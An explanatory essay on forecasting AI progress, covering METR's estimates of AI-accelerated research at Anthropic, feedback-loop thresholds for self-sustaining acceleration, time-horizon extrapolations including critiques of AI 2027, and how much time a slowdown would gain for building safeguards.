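In the simplest model, the speed-up multiplies progress directly, so a lasting 2x speed-up doubles the number of points the capability index gains each year. In Jones's model, a 2x speed-up of research effort has the same effect as doubling the staff in the table above. Progress is twice as fast at first, 1.2 times as fast after a year and 1.06 times as fast after two, and the total lead never exceeds about seven and a half months.

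For progress to stay twice as fast in that example, efficiency would have to grow ninefold a year, and so would research effort. Since the human staff triples every year, the speed-up from AI would also have to triple every year, from 2x to 6x after one year and 18x after two. A forecaster who reads that AI has doubled the pace of research should therefore check whether the figure refers to effort or to results.

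Most measurements of the speed-up are rough measurements of effort. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, whose median estimate of the gain from AI tools was 1.4x to 2x for the value of their work, but 3x for speed. They estimated a gain in value of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

Anthropic's developers produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived. The Decoder reported that the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a survey of 130 employees, the median estimate of the boost from Claude Mythos Preview was 4x, which Anthropic also considers a little high.

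A METR note (2026) shows why researchers who produce eight times as much code may not produce eight times as much research. If they spent half their time coding before AI, and the other half of their work has not changed, a standard production function implies that research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the factor is 2.3 to 2.7. These figures assume that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, but AI may simply write longer programs. But they also leave out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

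### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Anthropic also tracks automation directly with an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" with only general human direction. This share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

The index measures a share of the work, which is a level, and converting it into a speed-up requires further assumptions. If Claude's 26% takes no time and people need as long as before for the remaining 74%, research becomes 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. By the same calculation, a share of 50% gives 2x and a share of 90% gives 10x, so equal increases in the index produce larger and larger increases in speed. The true speed-up could be higher than 1.35x because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or lower if Claude leads mostly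 the less important tasks.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less definite private version of the report, with a central estimate just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

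The factor of two matters because it is part of the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if overall capability is advancing, or is about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

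Days later, METR published its independent assessment, which included the estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace on Anthropic's own index. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much. He promised a report on Anthropic's own analysis.

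METR's figure measures results, unlike the surveys. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, according to The Indian Express, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, according to Noahpinion.

If compute contributed at its old pace, software progress must have sped up by much more than 1.9x. In the earlier calculation, with compute growing 5x a year and efficiency 3x, software supplied about 40% of the yearly gain. For the total gain to reach 1.9 times its old value, software's contribution has to rise from 0.4 to 1.3 of that old value, or about 3.2-fold. This is close to the gains in research effort that METR derives in its note from the volume of code. The 40% is uncertain, however, and if software had supplied 60% of the earlier gains, its pace would have risen 2.5-fold.

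In the worked example of Jones's model, a single doubling of research effort would have lost most of its influence on the growth rate after a year. If that example is roughly right, AI's contribution must have kept growing to hold the pace at about twice the old one, and METR did find that it grew over time. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. These answers come from informal polls and interviews.

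### How strong the feedback loop is

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much *more* AI adds to research each time it improves. A 2x speed-up describes only what AI adds today, so it does not by itself mean that acceleration will continue. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute.

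To find the threshold, they follow a small improvement around the loop. If software efficiency rises by 1%, the ECI rises by 0.065 points. This makes AI researchers better and raises research effort by 0.065 × u, where u is the effect of one ECI point. The extra effort in turn raises efficiency by r times as much. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the loop returns more than the original 1%:

r × u × 6.5 > 1

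Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The threshold for u is then about 0.15. To reach it, each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The paper has almost no direct evidence on u, but estimates it from the period since coding agents appeared. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI was not clearly raising engineers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it has grown about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop returns about 0.56% for every 1% put in, a little over half of the 1% it needs.

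Naam is more sceptical, calculating in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Much of the gap between the two estimates could come from the productivity figure. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. If productivity actually rose only 1.4-fold over those 16 points, the low end of METR's survey, u is about 2% and the loop would have to be seven times as strong.

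One of Naam's arguments in September was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's findings at Anthropic weaken that argument, at least for one company and for well-defined tasks. They do not refute his calculation, because AI can double the pace of research even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain further acceleration.

The conclusion that the loop is too weak also depends on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest of the published estimates, and research effort grows threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point. The loop would then already be self-sustaining at 9%. But research effort may have been growing much faster than threefold a year, which would make r lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

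The value of u is also unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The self-reports from Anthropic allow a rough test of whether the loop is above the threshold. At 15% per point, productivity doubles every 4.5 points. Taken literally, the self-reports put the loop above the threshold if the internal model that doubled the reported gain from 6x to 12x is less than 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5. But people tend to overestimate what AI does for their productivity, and an individual's output is only one part of research effort.

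### Temporary and narrow acceleration

A loop that passes the threshold can still speed up growth only temporarily, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as a growth spurt. They give the example of a training process with two components, only one of which AI can improve. If each component initially costs 1 unit and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1. Even if AI cut that component's cost to zero, the total would still be 1, so overall efficiency can at most double. The result is a level effect, although for a while it looks like accelerating growth.

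Some components also have natural limits. If a program uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, further work can at most double its speed. AI is likely to help most with work that can be checked automatically with little compute, such as making models run faster, and least with new designs that take a large experiment to test.

Acceleration could also be limited to the skills that AI research needs. The paper distinguishes these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so software efficiency and scores in coding and mathematics could accelerate while AI's usefulness in work that is harder to check rose at its old pace. But a narrow system might still discover methods that improve AI more generally, such as ways to learn from far fewer examples.

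In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the effect of capability on software progress the most uncertain link in the loop. They do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In later work at Anthropic, METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, as thezvi points out.

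## From a growth curve to a date

To turn a growth curve into a date, a forecaster chooses a threshold, counts the doublings between today's level and the threshold, and multiplies by the doubling time. If the doubling time T is constant,

time to threshold = T × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

METR's one-work-month threshold is 167 hours. In spring 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The threshold is 10.4 times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings away. Counting from the model's release in early April 2026, AI would reach the threshold in February 2027 (about 300 days) at METR's doubling time since 2024 of 89 days, in May 2027 (410 days) at a doubling time of four months, or in January 2028 (665 days) at METR's doubling time since 2019 of 196 days.

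If the doubling time starts at four months and each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches a work-month after about 465 days. Growth keeps slowing, but the horizon has no upper limit. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a work-month after about 365 days and becomes infinite after 40 months, ten times the initial doubling time.

| Doubling time | Days to a work-month (167 hours) | Days to a work-year (2,000 hours) | Days to ten work-years (20,000 hours) |
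|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 300 | 620 | 915 |
| Four months | 410 | 850 | 1,250 |
| 196 days | 665 | 1,365 | 2,015 |
| Four months, then 10% longer each time | 465 | 1,145 | 2,030 |
| Four months, then 10% shorter each time | 365 | 635 | 805 |

The last two paths reach a work-month only 100 days apart but reach ten work-years more than three years apart. Existing data cannot show which path is right, so the forecaster's assumptions matter more at higher thresholds.

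High thresholds are also harder to interpret. The tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. One of the original METR study's main authors points out that an AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or might be able to do the whole job alone. METR had no tasks that could settle the question.

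### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

If a forecaster believes the horizon is 16 hours but it is 4, the forecast leaves out two doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI reaches every threshold eight months later than forecast, whether it is a work-month or ten work-years.

An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more when the threshold is more doublings away. If the true doubling time is five months instead of four, the work-month arrives about 100 days later than forecast, and ten work-years arrive more than 300 days later. For thresholds more than eight doublings away, this one-month error causes a longer delay than overstating the level fourfold.

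An error in the level causes a fixed delay only while the growth rate is constant. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same fourfold error delays the date for the work-month by about 160 days but the date for ten work-years by less than 80. The delay shrinks because the two missing doublings come at the end of the path, and later doublings take less time.

### Higher reliability and messier work

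The choice between 50% and 80% reliability mostly affects the level. METR's 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons and have grown at almost the same rate. A forecaster who requires 80% success therefore has to add 2 to 2.6 doublings, or eight to ten months at a doubling time of four months.

Some work requires a success rate much higher than 80%. METR's researcher gives a figure of 98% or higher for tasks where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to detect. METR cannot measure horizons at that level, but its success formula gives a rough estimate of the delay. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 98% horizon is about 90 times shorter than its 50% horizon. That adds 6.5 doublings, or 26 months. The true delay could be very different, because the formula is least reliable near 0% and 100%.

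Running a model several times may not make up for low reliability. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, according to METR. Repeated attempts would help only on the remaining tasks.

Real work has standards that automatic tests don't check. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgements. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests but only about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews.

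METR describes this as roughly a sevenfold overstatement, or 2.8 doublings. Correcting for it delays a forecast by about 11 months if the doubling time is four months. METR (2025) had earlier reached a similar result, inspecting 15 AI-written changes by hand and finding none ready to merge. Even those that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of human work on average.

METR could not establish whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' approval rate is growing. The approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant among models that were the best available when released. Unlike human programmers, the agents could not revise their work after feedback, so the sevenfold gap may shrink with better prompting or a round of review.

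Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening, which would mean the forecasts have the growth rate wrong. In the earlier calculation from OpenAI's records, the 80% horizon was only 17 minutes in October 2026 and was doubling every 18 months. At that rate, a horizon of one work-month at 80% reliability is about 14 years away, compared with three years if the horizon doubled every four months. Two readings from a changing mix of tasks are far too little to support the 14-year forecast, but they are a reason to track real work as well as benchmarks.

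### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The most widely discussed forecast based on time horizons comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends METR's 80% horizon.

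*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, works out the equations behind this method. The forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and a similar probability to one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling. They also added a speed-up from AI's help with research, so even their "exponential" version grew superexponentially.

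Jurkovic put the threshold for a superhuman coder at a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland put it at ten years, which is 80 times longer. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months and AI does not speed up research, AI reaches the two thresholds 28 months apart. If each doubling instead takes less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months and the gap is less than eight months, so the choice of threshold has little effect on the date.

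Titotal's most striking objection is that the date when the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on the starting horizon. A model that could handle only nanosecond tasks today would still reach an infinite horizon in 45 months. The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the initial doubling time, because how easy the next doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. This reply rules out the nanosecond case, but it does not show that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

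The forecasters expected each doubling to take less time than the last, partly because they thought long tasks differ less from one another in the skills they need. They thought that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and a 10% reduction per doubling gives 0.9⁶, or about a half. Titotal doubted that this holds for AI, because there are far more worked examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

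Another reason was that a system better than people at tasks of every length should have an infinite horizon. The forecasters were unsure of this in 2025, because METR scores an AI by its own success rate, without comparing it with a person's. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, as it does for people, even a superhuman AI has a finite horizon. The forecasters still later made the infinite horizon one of their main arguments. Titotal found the idea unreasonable, because an infinite horizon, taken literally, means a task that would take a person unlimited time. Even if horizons eventually become infinite, the acceleration could start after the next ten doublings.

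The forecasters also cited METR's faster trend since 2024. Titotal thought the speedup could equally be a new constant rate or a one-time boost. To show how little the data constrained the choice, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's horizons, each with three adjustable constants. The curves fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one became infinite and the other reached only a few months.

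The forecasters accepted some of titotal's corrections. Fixing the errors that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few smaller changes, moved Lifland's median date in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. But they later decided they had given superexponential growth too little weight. Their newer model is still very sensitive to this assumption. According to METR's researcher, changing the one parameter that sets how quickly doublings get easier can move its forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

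### Extrapolating the help that AI gives programmers

The AI Futures Project has since moved away from time horizons as its main guide, partly because of that sensitivity and partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. (An *automated coder* is an AI that the leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human programmers.) In August 2026 the group gave the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

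An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates the excess over 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for this excess, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028 under the simple model.

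Changing one estimate at a time shows which errors matter:

| Estimate changed | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 4.2 | 15 |
| Automated coder at 32x instead of 20x | 5.0 | 25 |
| Current uplift of 1.04x instead of 2x | 8.9 | 44 |

The last row uses roughly the lowest figure that Kokotajlo considers plausible. The date is sensitive to the current uplift because the excess over 1 can be very small. An uplift of 1.04x is about half as large as one of 2x, but its excess is 25 times smaller, so it takes almost five more doublings to reach the same level.

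The evidence for the doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. If staff always overstate the excess over 1x by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. But the first figure is a median from a survey of heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from the change in method. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is longer than the two months the raw figures imply.

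The group's third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also expect surprises that the model leaves out. One of them lowered the model's 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

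### Progress at 75% of a scenario's pace

The AI Futures Project has also compared events with the predictions in *AI 2027* and estimates that progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It calculates that if progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo adds that at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

At 75% of the scenario's pace, every interval takes a third longer. The group's dates are consistent with the scenario's automated coder arriving about 20 months after April 2025, around December 2026. At the 75% pace, those 20 months become 27, which moves the date to mid-2027. At 60%, they become 33, which moves it to January 2028. A milestone 40 months into the scenario would be delayed by twice as many months.

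The scenario's timeline has to be stretched from its start. By August 2026, 16 months had passed, and AI, moving at 75% of the scenario's pace, had made 12 months of the scenario's progress. The remaining eight months of progress would take almost 11 months. Someone who stretched only the four months left before December 2026 would expect the automated coder in January 2027, more than five months too early.

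The 75% is an average of measures that gave different results. In August the group said its biggest error was on the public salience of AI, which had not increased in the survey it relied on. AI's help with research was also well behind the scenario, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. After METR's November report on Anthropic, thezvi judged that the research speed-up was several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the tasks OpenAI's agents can complete reliably in real work are much shorter than the scenario predicted. The average hides these differences, which matter because when an automated coder arrives may depend on whichever ability develops most slowly.

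### How earlier forecasts have done

The time-horizon forecast in *AI 2027* can be compared with one measurement from a year later. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours in April 2026. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon is 1.9 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released that month. Both curves were too low by less than a factor of two, and they were too close together for the result to support one over the other.

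Adding AI's help with research made the forecast much less accurate. By titotal's calculation, the superexponential curve with this addition and Jurkovic's median estimates would reach a horizon of 1.5 months by mid-2026. The measured horizon was 3.1 hours, more than six doublings short. The forecasters' full range also included much later dates.

METR's own extrapolation, which predicted a horizon of one work-month in 2030, has probably erred in the other direction, by giving too late a date. If the best models could complete week-long tasks in November 2026, as reported, a work-month was about two doublings away. Even at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, they would take until around the end of 2027. The newer tasks are not fully comparable with the old ones, but a 2030 date would now require growth to slow sharply.

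Many experts also expected slower growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its panel's predictions of the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, and the record when it opened was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Doubling time this implies |
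|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 3.5 hours | 209 days |
| General public | 3.0 hours | 255 days |

On 8 May, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. With more than seven months left in the year, this was already above the public's median forecast and about an eighth of a doubling below the experts'. Doubling every four months from the survey's starting record would have given 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

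Part of the panel's error may have been in the starting level rather than the growth rate. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview on 7 April, before the survey opened, but METR had not yet published its measurement of the model. The true level was therefore already about one doubling above the 1.5 hours that panelists started from. The new measurement is also uncertain, because METR considers 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable and derives the 80% horizon from the same fitted curve.

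The panel's longer forecasts imply a much greater slowdown. The median expert gave 2030 as the year by which there was an even chance that an AI would have completed eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. From 3.1 hours in April 2026, an eight-hour horizon is only 1.4 doublings away, so even on the 196-day trend, AI would reach it by the end of 2026.

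Forecasters have also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about 2x, although the low end of its range was 1.3x.

### Danger thresholds and time to prepare

Some decisions depend on a system's level of capability. If a system becomes dangerous once it can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack alone, a company needs safeguards before its system reaches that ability. Slow growth does not justify releasing a system that has already passed the threshold.

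Growth rates determine how much time people have to prepare. Suppose a work-month horizon is the danger threshold and the safeguards take a year to build. If the horizon doubles every four months, work has to start three doublings earlier, when the horizon is 21 hours. Work can wait until the horizon is 46 hours if the doubling time is 196 days, but has to start at just under 10 hours if it is 89 days, when the horizon may still seem safely below the threshold.

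Governments often need much longer than a year to pass laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He is concerned about the difference between how fast AI advances and how fast institutions act. If the aim is to have laws ready before AI reaches a given capability threshold, faster institutions would help as much as slower AI.

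### How much time a slowdown gains

In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing the pace of AI development. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, halving it would only return the company to its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, the period Infobae gives as METR's baseline.

Halving a constant growth rate doubles the time to any threshold. If the doubling time is eight months instead of four, going from 16 hours to a work-month takes about 820 days instead of 410. AI still reaches the threshold unless growth stops. The extra 410 days are useful only if people use them, for example to build safeguards or pass laws. If safety researchers rely on the same AI systems, a slowdown may delay some of their work too.

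The time gained depends on when the slowdown starts. If developers wait until the horizon is 84 hours, only one doubling remains before it reaches a work-month, and halving the growth rate gains four months instead of more than a year.

If growth stops for six months and then resumes at the old rate, the pause delays every later threshold by six months. This is a level effect, whereas a lasting slowdown is a growth effect and delays more distant thresholds by more. The delay from a pause is shorter than six months if researchers keep finding improvements during it and apply them all at once afterwards.

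Limiting compute would slow growth without stopping it. Suppose, as estimated earlier, that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold. If compute stopped growing and software efficiency kept improving at the same rate, progress would fall to about 42% of its former rate, and a threshold five years away would be nearly 12 years away. Software progress would probably slow as well without larger experiments, which would lengthen the delay. Improvements in AI's ability to do research could shorten it.

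A slowdown at one company does not delay the threshold for the whole industry if its rivals continue at the old pace. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes Anthropic's proposal that AI companies, including itself, prepare for a coordinated slowdown if their models begin building their own successors. The trigger is therefore a level of capability. If growth is already accelerating by then, a later slowdown produces a shorter delay. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, the curve reaches infinity at 40 months. Halving the pace from the start moves that date to 80 months, halving it after 20 months moves it to 60, and halving it after 36 months moves it to 44.
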